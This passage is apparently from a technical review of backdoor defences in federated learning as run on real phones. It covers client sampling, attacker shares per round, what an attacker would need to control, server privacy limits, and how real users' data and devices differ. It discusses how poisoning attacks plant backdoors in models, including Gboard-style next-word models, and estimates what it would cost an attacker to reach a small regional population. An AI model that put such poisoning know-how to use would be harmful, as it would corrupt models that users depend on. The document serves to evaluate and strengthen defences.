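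The daily cycle can also change the share of attackers among available devices. A malicious device that stays plugged in is available day and night. If such devices make up 1% of those available at the busiest time, their share rises to about 4% when the number of honest devices falls to a quarter of its peak.

Many phones start a round without contributing to it. Bonawitz and colleagues report that between 6% and 10% dropped out on average, and Huba and colleagues saw up to 10%. To compensate, Google's server invited 130% of the devices it needed and closed the round once enough had replied. In one sample of its logs, 75% of training sessions ended in a successful upload, 22% finished training but reported too late, and 2% stopped early. The server was therefore discarding honest work before any defence had rejected an update, and a defence's false positives would add to that loss.

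### How often the same phone returns

If the server picks clients at random, the average number of appearances per client is

rounds × clients per round / population

The table applies this to a common simulation and to a modest phone system.

| | Simulation | Phone system |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 1,000 |
| Rounds | 200 | 2,000 |
| Average appearances per client | 20 | 2 |
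| Average wait for a fifth appearance | 50 rounds | 5,000 rounds |

The phone system trains for ten times as many rounds, with 100 times as many clients in each, but each client takes part a tenth as many times on average. About 5% of its phones would take part at least five times in the 2,000 rounds, and about 14% would never take part. If the population were Meta's 100 million and the rounds stayed the same, at most one device in fifty would ever take part.

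Random selection is a simplification. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Federated Learning in Practice* that the server has limited control over which devices take part, because each device checks locally whether it meets the conditions. A phone that charges on Wi-Fi every night will take part more often than average, and one that rarely has Wi-Fi may never take part.

Google also deliberately limits how often a device can return, because its privacy guarantee is stronger when each device contributes rarely and at long intervals. After taking part, a phone has to wait for a timer to run out before it can take part again. The table gives the results for five of the next-word models from 2023. The averages assume the minimum of 6,500 devices per round, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

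| Model | Rounds | Estimated population | Average appearances | Maximum appearances | Shortest gap, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 530 | 0.83 million | 4.2 | 8 | 54 |
| German, Germany | 930 | 3.24 million | 1.9 | 4 | 212 |
| English, India | 1,290 | 7.72 million | 1.1 | 6 | 170 |
| English, United States | 2,800 | 13 million | 1.4 | 7 | 371 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 3,600 | 16.6 million | 1.4 | 3 | 909 |

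A gap of at least 54 rounds prevents any phone that follows its timer from taking part in two consecutive rounds. FLDetector would therefore lack the previous round's update, which it uses to predict a client's next one.

FedMAST's drift check needs each client to appear five times. In eight of the 20 training runs, no device could appear that often. In the other twelve, a device that returned as soon as it was allowed to would have made its fifth appearance between 41% and 75% of the way through training. Most devices never reached five appearances. Lengthening the training run would help little, since the extra training would serve only to give the defence time to start.

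### How many attackers land in one round

When a share b of a large population is malicious and the server picks n clients at random, the chance that attackers make up at least half of the round is

P = Σ C(n, k) bᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k ≥ n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. With 10% malicious clients and ten picked per round, the result is 0.16%, or about three rounds in 2,000. That may be enough to matter, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to plant a backdoor under plain averaging.

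| Malicious share of the population | 10 per round | 100 per round | 1,000 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 30% | 15% | 0.002% | Practically zero |
| 45% | 50% | 18% | 0.08% |

When a round includes many clients, attackers are very unlikely to be the majority unless they control nearly half of the population. In this respect, a defence that relies on an honest majority is safer in a real phone system than in a simulation with ten clients per round.

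Many experiments avoid this variation by fixing the number of attackers in each round. Sun and colleagues compared this approach with random sampling on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. When 3.3% of clients were malicious, the fixed schedule put exactly one attacker in every round. Random sampling also gives one on average, but about 36% of rounds contain none and 26% contain two or more. The fixed schedule made the attack slightly more effective, so it was a reasonable choice for measuring an attack's strength. It is less suitable for testing a defence, because it leaves out the occasional round with many attackers.

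The opposite problem arises when an experiment puts all its attackers in the same round. Lian and colleagues found that the image experiments with repeated poisoning in the original divided-trigger attack forced every attacker into every attack round. If four of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, all four appear together in about one round in 18,700. Most later studies sample clients at random, but several report the number of malicious clients in the population without reporting how many took part in each round.

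This omission can matter more than the design of the attack. When Lian and colleagues increased the number of attackers and kept the trigger the same, the average ASR rose by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. In one set of tests, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates achieved an ASR within 6.1 points of that achieved by four attackers who sent one each. ASR depends mostly on how many malicious updates reach the model, which depends on the schedule as well as the number of attackers.

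### AGSD and rounds with a malicious majority

In *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) reused the test settings of two earlier defences, one of them FLAME, but sampled clients at random. They typically made 45% of the clients malicious, so random sampling could break the assumption of an honest majority. The ASR rose gradually, with sudden jumps in the rounds where attackers outnumbered honest clients.

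Their own defence, AGSD, does not assume that the larger group is honest. Each round has four steps:

1. The server rescales all the updates to their median length and averages them into a preliminary model.
2. It sorts the updates into two groups, based on how far each client's model lies from the preliminary model and from the previous global model.
3. It takes about 50 clean images and changes them slightly so that the preliminary model misclassifies them. It then runs every client's model on the changed images. Backdoored models tend to put many of these images in the attacker's target class, and to do so with high confidence. The server turns both signs into a trust score for each client and keeps the group with the higher average.
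4. It updates a running trust record for each client and accepts only those clients in the chosen group whose record is positive.

AGSD did better than the competing defences in most tests, and its accuracy was at most 5% below the best result. It also worked when the server had no clean images from the task. For example, the server could use photographs from CIFAR-10 for a model that classifies traffic signs.

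The third step is the useful one when a system samples its clients, because it can pick the honest group even when that group is smaller. The fourth step depends on clients returning. If a phone takes part only once or twice, its trust record contains little more than the current round's score. AGSD also has to examine each client's model separately, so it can't be used with secure aggregation.

### How many phones an attacker could control

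A test with one attacker among ten clients in every round represents a population in which 10% of the devices are malicious, or a million phones in a system of ten million.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that an attacker could not realistically control a large share of clients. Gboard had about a billion installations, so the 25% assumed in some attack papers would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones, at roughly $25 each, or take over other people's, while avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. Someone with that much control over other people's phones could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

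They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of devices for attackers who can only change the data on a phone, and at 0.01% for those who control the training software. Ali and colleagues' 45% is 450 times the higher limit. But the limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they know a production system unusually well but have an interest in its being safe.

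Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which 25 to 50 took part in each round. At realistic shares of attackers, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point under norm clipping and two other robust aggregation rules. It fell further under plain averaging, but it is unclear by how much. For attackers who control 0.01% of clients on FEMNIST, the loss is given as ten percentage points in the paper's introduction but about two in its results section.

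All these attacks are designed to ruin accuracy, so the results do not show that backdoors fail at the same shares of malicious users. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that backdoors became much less effective when fewer than 1% of users were malicious. That supports the general argument, but the smallest share they tested was 0.33%, well above the limits proposed here.

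Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to sampling, because many rounds contain no attacker. This explanation also fits systems with small rounds better than those with large ones. With 50 clients per round and 0.1% malicious devices, only about 5% of rounds contain an attacker. With the 6,500 devices per round that Google used in 2023, the same malicious share would put six or seven attackers in the average round and at least one in almost every round. Each attacker would have very little weight among 6,500 devices, which gives real protection if the server also limits the size of updates. But an operator with rounds this large cannot rely on attack-free rounds to let a backdoor fade or to build up a clean history.

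Another weakness is the use of Gboard's total installations. Google trains a separate model for each language and region, and an attacker may need to reach only one of these populations. For the Portuguese model, 0.1% is 830 phones. At $25 each, they would cost about $21,000, which far more people could afford than the price of 250 million phones. An operator should therefore be most cautious about assuming a tiny share of attackers in the smallest populations.

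Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already prevents one person from posing as many devices. Google's safeguard is remote attestation, which checks that a request comes from a genuine device running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect against content farms, where people use many unmodified phones to steer a model with misleading input.

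If the low estimates are right, a false positive rate that seems excellent in a test with 20% attackers may be hard to justify for a defence that rejects clients in real training. Suppose 0.1% of the 6,500 devices in a round are malicious and a detector performs as well as SURA did on CIFAR-100, with a recall of 95.2% and a false positive rate of 1.65%. It would catch about six attackers per round and reject about 107 honest devices, so roughly 95% of its rejections would be mistakes. If only 0.01% were malicious, it would still reject about 107 honest devices per round but would catch less than one attacker on average.

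### What the server can link

A server can keep a record of each client only if it can recognise clients, and Google designed its system to prevent this. In the 2018 project, phones sent the server information about which training task they belonged to, but nothing that identified the device or its user. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the later arrangement in more detail. The attestation token that a phone sends contains no device identifier. The training service discards the token and the phone's IP address before it combines the updates, and it does not log individual updates.

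FoolsGold, FLDetector, FedMAST's drift check and AGSD's trust record could not run on such a system without changes to its privacy design. The operator could give each phone a stable pseudonym, but that would let the server link contributions from the same phone, which the current design is meant to prevent.

Keeping the record on the phone avoids this problem. Google uses a timer on the phone and Meta uses a participation history to spread participation fairly or to limit it, and neither method needs a list of devices at the server. A security defence cannot rely on these records in the same way, because an attacker who controls the training software also controls the record. The calculated limits on appearances therefore hold only for phones that follow the rules. Attestation makes the limits harder to break, but the server has no list it can use to check whether phones obey them.

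### What the server can see

Secure aggregation also hides individual updates from the server. Google's 2019 version could handle only a few hundred devices at a time, because the computation it required grew with the square of their number. The server therefore divided larger rounds into groups, obtained one total per group and added up the totals. It could in principle compare the group totals, but in a group of 300, a single malicious update of normal size makes up only a three-hundredth of the total. Daly and colleagues report that a newer protocol handles thousands of clients per round and models with millions of parameters.

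Two of the 20 production training runs from 2023 used secure aggregation, which made training noticeably slower. In the other 18, a defence inside the training service could have examined each update individually without any employee seeing it.

Google's server adds each update to a running total as it arrives and does not store it. Norm clipping fits this design, and so does FLTrust, which needs only the server's own update and one client's update at a time. Krum compares every pair of updates, so the server would have to store all 6,500 and make about 21 million comparisons per round, each over millions of parameters.

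Defences that score or reject individual clients don't work under secure aggregation, whether they use clean data, past rounds or comparisons within the round. The remaining defences act on the combined model or on the phone itself. Google's engineers can access the combined model after each round, which is all that BaFFLe's server needs. TrojanDam's training on unrelated images and CLIP-Fed's teaching step also use only the combined model.

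Each phone can clip the norm of its own update before sending it. Google already does this for privacy, and the server then adds noise to the total. Clipping and noise both weakened backdoors in experiments by Sun and colleagues, so a system with differential privacy probably has some protection already. But Xu and colleagues designed these steps to protect honest users, and their guarantee covers only clients that behave correctly. A compromised phone could skip the clipping, and a server that sees only the total could not tell which phone had done so.

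Meta's system raises a further problem because it can train without rounds. Each device sends its update when it is ready, and another device takes its place. The server changes the model whenever it has received a set number of updates, some of which were computed from older versions of the model than others. An honest update from a slow phone may then look unusual simply because the model has changed since the phone began training, and a defence that compares updates would have to allow for this.

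Huba and colleagues combine this with secure aggregation based on a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor area that CrowdGuard uses. The protected area could not run a defence in this design, because it never receives the updates. Each device sends it only a 16-byte seed, which it uses to work out how to remove the random mask from the total.

Google's planned system, described by Daly and colleagues, could allow a defence to examine single updates without revealing them to the operator. Phones would encrypt what they upload so that only programs they had approved could process it, inside protected hardware, and the defence could be one of those programs. Its source code would be open to outside inspection, so attackers could study it too. Methods such as Coward and SURA, which depend on a secret class or secret images, would need to keep those secrets out of the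 published code. Recognising returning phones would remain difficult, because some of the privacy methods require that the software passing data between the protected areas does not know which devices take part in each round.

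## How much data and devices differ in real deployments

Most tests of backdoor defences simulate differences between clients by dividing the classes of a standard image dataset unevenly among them. Real clients also differ in what their data look like, how much data they have and when their devices can train. Researchers know about these differences mostly from public datasets and one keyboard app, because the companies that train on phones have released few details.

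### A worked Dirichlet split

To split a ten-class dataset, the experimenter draws ten shares that add up to one for each client, with one share per class. A computer can do this by drawing a random number for each class from a gamma distribution with that class's own parameter, then dividing each number by the total. When the parameters are far below 1, one number is usually much larger than the others, so most of the client's data comes from a single class.

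Papers set these parameters in two ways but use the symbol α for both. Some give each class the full value α. Others, such as *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divide α among the classes, so with α = 0.1 and ten classes, each class gets 0.01. The table shows how many images of each class a typical client with 100 images would hold, starting with its most common class.

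| How α is used | α = 0.1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full value for each class | 76, 18, 5, 1, then none | 32, 20, 14, 11, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 0 |
| Divided among the ten classes | 100, then none | 79, 16, 4, 1, then none |

The same α can therefore describe very different levels of unevenness. With ten classes, an α of 0.1 under the first method is equivalent to an α of 1 under the second. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, equivalent values differ by a factor of 100. If a paper reports α without the method, readers can't tell how uneven its data were.

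When α = 1, every combination of class shares is equally likely. With ten balanced classes, a client's most common class then makes up about 29% of its data on average, compared with 10% if clients were identically distributed. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) nevertheless treats α = 1 as equivalent to identically distributed clients.

That paper, like Ye and colleagues, divides each class among the clients, which also gives them unequal amounts of data. With 100 clients and ten equally large classes, the standard deviation of the amount of data per client is about 95% of the mean at α = 0.1 and 33% at α = 0.9.

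### What a split by class leaves out

*A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) separates the ways clients' data can differ into labels, features, amounts, and place or time. A Dirichlet split by class gives clients uneven labels and sometimes uneven amounts of data, but it does not make one client's photos darker than another's, give clients data in different languages, or change their data between morning and evening.

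*Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) found that a Dirichlet split changes the features little. It compared a Dirichlet split of an image dataset among ten clients, at α = 0.1, with a "geometric" split that also separates clients by how their images look. The differences in class mix were similar, at 0.57 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the differences in features were about 18 times larger with the geometric split.

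Some devices record different inputs from others. *Device-Tier Heterogeneity in Federated Health-Risk Scoring* (2026) describes this problem for home health equipment sold in several tiers. An honest client without a sensor cannot train the model on that sensor's readings, so its update would probably look unusual to a server designed for clients that all have the same inputs.

Another experiment suggests that splitting data by class makes excluding a client look less harmful. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) divided handwritten characters among clients either by writer or by class, and compared how well the model performed on clients that had and had not taken part in training. The model did clearly worse on clients that had not taken part when the data was split by writer, but the gap was much smaller when it was split by class, even though the class mixes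 were more uneven.

This is probably because a simulated client's images look like everyone else's. Wrongly rejecting that client does little harm, since the model can learn to recognise its cars and frogs from other clients, whereas no other client can supply a particular real person's handwriting.

### Datasets split by real user

Several public datasets keep each person's data together. *LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark built from such data, including FEMNIST, the tweets of Sentiment140 and a month of Reddit comments. *FLAIR* (Song, Granqvist and Talwar, 2022), from Apple, is a similar benchmark of Flickr photographs. In *FLINT*, Wang, Kannan and colleagues (2023) describe data from LinkedIn's applications, from which they removed many of the clients.

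| Dataset | Clients | Mean examples per client | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 3,550 writers | 227 | Standard deviation 89 |
| Sentiment140 | 660,120 Twitter users | 2.4 | Standard deviation 4.7 |
| Reddit | 1,660,820 users | 34 | Standard deviation 63 |
| Stack Overflow | 342,477 users for training | 397 | One user has over 80,000 |
| FLAIR | 51,414 Flickr users | 8.3 | 2.3% of users hold half the images |
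| LinkedIn, advertising | 700,000 | 99 | Standard deviation 667, maximum 39,731 |
| LinkedIn, dataset C | 16,422,290 | 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.5, maximum 406 |

FEMNIST is the only one of these datasets that often appears in tests of defences, but it is among the least like a phone system. It has real differences in handwriting, but only a few thousand clients, and most of them hold similar amounts of data. In LinkedIn's advertising data, the standard deviation of the number of examples per client is almost seven times the mean. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the largest client counts about 400 times as much as the average client.

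Reddit most resembles a phone keyboard in task and number of users, though people probably write public comments differently from private messages. Stack Overflow is also large, but its posts are mostly technical. It does include change over time, because its training posts date from before 2018 and its test posts from after, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*.

Researchers often remove the users who would make these datasets most realistic. According to *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), the Stack Overflow data exclude users with fewer than 100 sentences. *Federated Reconstruction* (2021) also caps each remaining user at 1,000 sentences. For Sentiment140, *Federated Meta-Learning with Fast Convergence and Efficient Communication* (2018) drops users with fewer than 25 tweets. The mean is 2.4 tweets per user, so this cutoff must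 exclude at least 90% of users.

Caldas and colleagues found that this choice can hide poor results. When they included Sentiment140 users with as few as three tweets, the median user's accuracy fell only slightly, but accuracy at the 25th percentile fell sharply.

FLAIR is the best public dataset match for a photo application, since its users have different cameras, interests and surroundings. But Song and colleagues removed pictures with faces to protect privacy, and phone photo libraries contain many of them. They also found that colour and brightness differed only slightly more between real users than when the photos were randomly divided in the same unequal amounts. Much of the apparent difference between users came from how few photos most of them had. The comparison covered only one class and used a crude measure, so it doesn't rule out larger differences in what the photos show.

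*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, recommends using natural splits where they exist, keeping a Dirichlet split as a controlled baseline, and reporting client sizes and the classes each client covers. The natural split would show whether a defence rejects updates from real people, and the Dirichlet split would show how much unevenness the defence can tolerate.

### What real splits do to accuracy

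*FedScale* (Lai, Dai and colleagues, 2021) prepared 20 datasets divided by real user and compared the same models trained on divided and on evenly mixed data. With plain averaging, dividing the data by user lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 78.5% on FEMNIST and from 81.4% to 70.3% on OpenImage, a set of Flickr photographs. Accuracy on Amazon reviews hardly changed, at 66.1% and 65.8%.

The most extreme simulated splits do more damage than this. In the original Dirichlet experiments on CIFAR-10, plain averaging fell to about 30% accuracy in the most uneven settings, compared with 86% for a model trained in one place. So a defence that fails at a very small α might still work on real data, although that would need to be tested separately. Conversely, a defence that succeeds with moderately uneven classes might still fail on real data, where handwriting, cameras and amounts of data can also differ.

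Average accuracy also hides poor performance on rare classes. Song and colleagues trained a model to recognise 17 broad types of object and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the model ranks the right images first. For "structure", which appears in the photos of 87% of users, the score was 90.1 when all the data were in one place and 86.0 with federated training. For "religion", which appears for only 1.4% of users, it fell from 19.9 to 8.2. Adding differential privacy to federated training reduced the scores to 65.9 for "structure" and 0.2 for "religion".

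These losses occurred with only honest clients and no backdoor defence. A server that also rejected unusual updates would start with a model that had barely learned the rare classes, and would probably reject updates from some of the few clients with examples of those classes.

Lai and colleagues tested clipping, a defence that limits the length of every update, on OpenImage data split by real user, with corrupted clients that flipped their labels. Earlier studies had reported that clipping stops such attacks without reducing accuracy, but they observed large drops in accuracy. An operator should therefore choose the clipping limit using data split by real user, not a simulated split.

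The number of clients per round also affects how much a defence reduces accuracy. In another of their experiments, the same amount of privacy noise reduced accuracy by 12.8% with 30 clients per round but only 4.6% with 100. Small simulations may therefore overstate the accuracy loss from defences that add noise.

### How phones differ in speed and availability

The most widely used measurements come from *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020). They recorded when 136,000 phones were charging, locked or on Wi-Fi during one week in early 2020. All the phones had the same keyboard app, and most users lived in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The researchers then simulated federated training twice, once with these records and realistic phone speeds, and once with identical phones that were always available.

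Training a model took an average of 1.74 times as long with realistic phones as with ideal ones. About 11.6% of the selected phones failed to return an update in time. Relative to accuracy with ideal phones, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5% to 4% on three public datasets and by 9.2% on text from the app. In one comparison on the app's text, accuracy was 8.15% with ideal phones and 7.47% with realistic ones.

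Which phones took part changed much more than accuracy did. The most active 30% of phones did 81% of the computing, compared with 54% in the ideal simulation. More than 30% of the phones had still not taken part when the model reached its target accuracy. The main cause was how people used and charged their phones, and slow hardware mattered less. Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues (2021) ran about 1,500 configurations in *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* and also found major effects on accuracy and fairness.

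In LinkedIn's figures for one application, 70% of devices were on Wi-Fi, 34% had a battery level of at least 80%, and 93% had a recent enough operating system. Wang and colleagues report that only 22% met all three conditions. That is the product of the three percentages, so it may be too low if people tend to charge their phones where they have Wi-Fi. The number of available devices fell to 15% of its weekly peak at the quietest times.

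LinkedIn's app ran on nearly 8,000 types of device. Lai and colleagues found that phones can differ by a factor of ten or more in computing speed and network capacity, and that many stay available for only a few minutes at a time, about as long as a round takes.

Much of the later research relies on the same week of data from 2020. FedScale uses it, as does *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026), which reports that most of the phones were available less than 40% of the time. The device benchmark FLHetBench is also built on this data, according to *Emulating Heterogeneous Client Execution in Federated Learning* (2026). Because these studies share a source, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) uses a different dataset, in which availability comes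 in bursts and only about 10% to 22% of clients are available at a time.

### Whether the missing phones hold different data

Uneven participation would matter less if the phones that rarely train held the same kinds of data as the others. This was the case in the simulations by Yang and colleagues, because the researchers assigned the phone records to clients at random. That may be why accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients hardly changed. It was 61.1% on FEMNIST in both simulations, and 2.33% and 2.27% on the app's text.

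Yang and colleagues tested random assignment on the app's text, where they could match each phone's record to its owner's writing. Matching the two made little difference to overall accuracy. That supports random assignment for measuring average accuracy, but accuracy could still be much lower for a small group of users without noticeably changing the average.

*Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of phone and the data on it are related. The study followed 53,253 phones in a European capital for two weeks in 2024 and sorted 178 phone models into three tiers by age, price and speed. People with high-tier phones moved over larger areas and visited more varied places. Their phones also recorded more data, averaging 155 points per trajectory, compared with 99 for low-tier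 phones.

At weekends, movement fell by up to 30% among people with cheaper or older phones, but by at most 17% among those with high-tier phones. Low-tier phones were also slightly more common in deprived neighbourhoods.

Zanella and colleagues then trained a model to predict where people would go next. Balancing the three tiers across the training groups made errors more equal between them, by up to 34% on their measure, without reducing accuracy. The experiment had only three large groups, each pooling data from many phones, so it does not show what happens when phones train individually. Still, it suggests that a server that leaves out slow phones to save time may also exclude a particular kind of user.

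### Consequences for each source of a reference

Some of the resulting problems for defences have direct evidence behind them, and others are inferences from the measurements above.

| Problem | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|
| A root dataset misses rare users | Inferred from how rare some classes are; tests with a skewed class mix are simulated |
| A baseline recorded at night does not fit the day | Inferred; only the change in participants and in the model's loss is measured |
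| A record of returning clients covers mainly the most active phones | Inferred from measured participation |
| Honest minorities look like attackers | Measured in simulations and on real hospital data; inferred for phones |
| Clipping reduces accuracy for real users | Measured in a simulation with real users' data |

A small root dataset can easily miss rare labels in FLAIR. The label "religion" applies to 866 of its 429,078 images. A random draw of 100 images, the number that the FLTrust paper found sufficient, would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them. With 500 images the chance is 64%. The finer labels are much rarer, and 1,255 of the 1,628 appear for fewer than one user in a thousand. If the root dataset lacks these objects, FLTrust could give little or no weight to honest clients whose updates mostly concern them, but nobody has tested this on FLAIR.

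The weekly cycle, like the daily one, is a problem for a defence that learns from earlier rounds, because a history collected on a weeknight contains no weekend rounds. Wang and colleagues also found that the clients picked in the first rounds can strongly affect the final model. If those clients also affect what a defence treats as normal, two runs of the same system could end up with different standards. The published tests of BaFFLe, FLDetector and FedMAST use a fixed pool of clients, so they can't measure how many honest updates each defence would reject as the pool changes.

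The evidence is clearest against methods that compare clients within a round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) warns that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives but does not measure the effect. In simulations, Ye and colleagues found that most detectors failed when classes were unevenly distributed, and many of FedMAST's wrongful rejections involved five clients' datasets.

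In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested the same concern on medical data split by its real sources, which were four hospitals or six centres or regions. Rules such as the median and centred clipping gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the Swiss hospital, which was the smallest and had 6% of the patients. In the cancer and skin-image data, larger institutions tended to lose influence, so an operator can't assume that only small clients are at risk.

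Because one centre held 53.4% of the skin images, weighting institutions by how much data they had made the weighted median follow that centre. When Malkani made it the attacker under unweighted rules, the loss of its honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, while the attack itself lowered it by only 2.3 to 3.8 points. In such a small group, wrongly rejecting a large honest hospital could do more harm than accepting some attacks. However, these attacks were designed to reduce accuracy, not to plant a backdoor.

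Unequal amounts of data across phones may have a similar effect. A client with two examples sends a noisy update, and one with 40,000 may train for far more steps than the rest. Both could look like outliers even if they are honest. This is an inference, because the studies of real phone data did not record how often a defence rejected such clients.

### What operators have not published

Yang and colleagues collected their own data partly because Google has not disclosed detailed records of how devices take part. LinkedIn reports availability relative to a peak it does not state. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Apple reports that "ABSOLUTE NUMBER of devices" had at least one usable example, which is apparently a placeholder for the real figure.

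The most useful missing figures would show how much honest updates vary in length and direction between regions, device types and times of day. A defender needs these figures to set a threshold, but no operator appears to have published them, or to have reported which groups of users a defence rejects most often in a live system. The public datasets contain the examples people produced, but not the updates their phones would have sent at a particular hour.

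The share of malicious devices in a live system is also unknown. Wang and colleagues point out that LinkedIn's advertising model would run inside other companies' apps, and one of those apps might control a large share of the participating clients. General estimates may miss this risk.

Operators could measure some of this without collecting anyone's data. Apple has a system that builds histograms from information on people's devices, and used it to find out how many devices had enough data for training. The same kind of query could count examples per device or record the lengths of updates by region and hour. Operators could then compare a simulated population with the real one before relying on a defence's test results.
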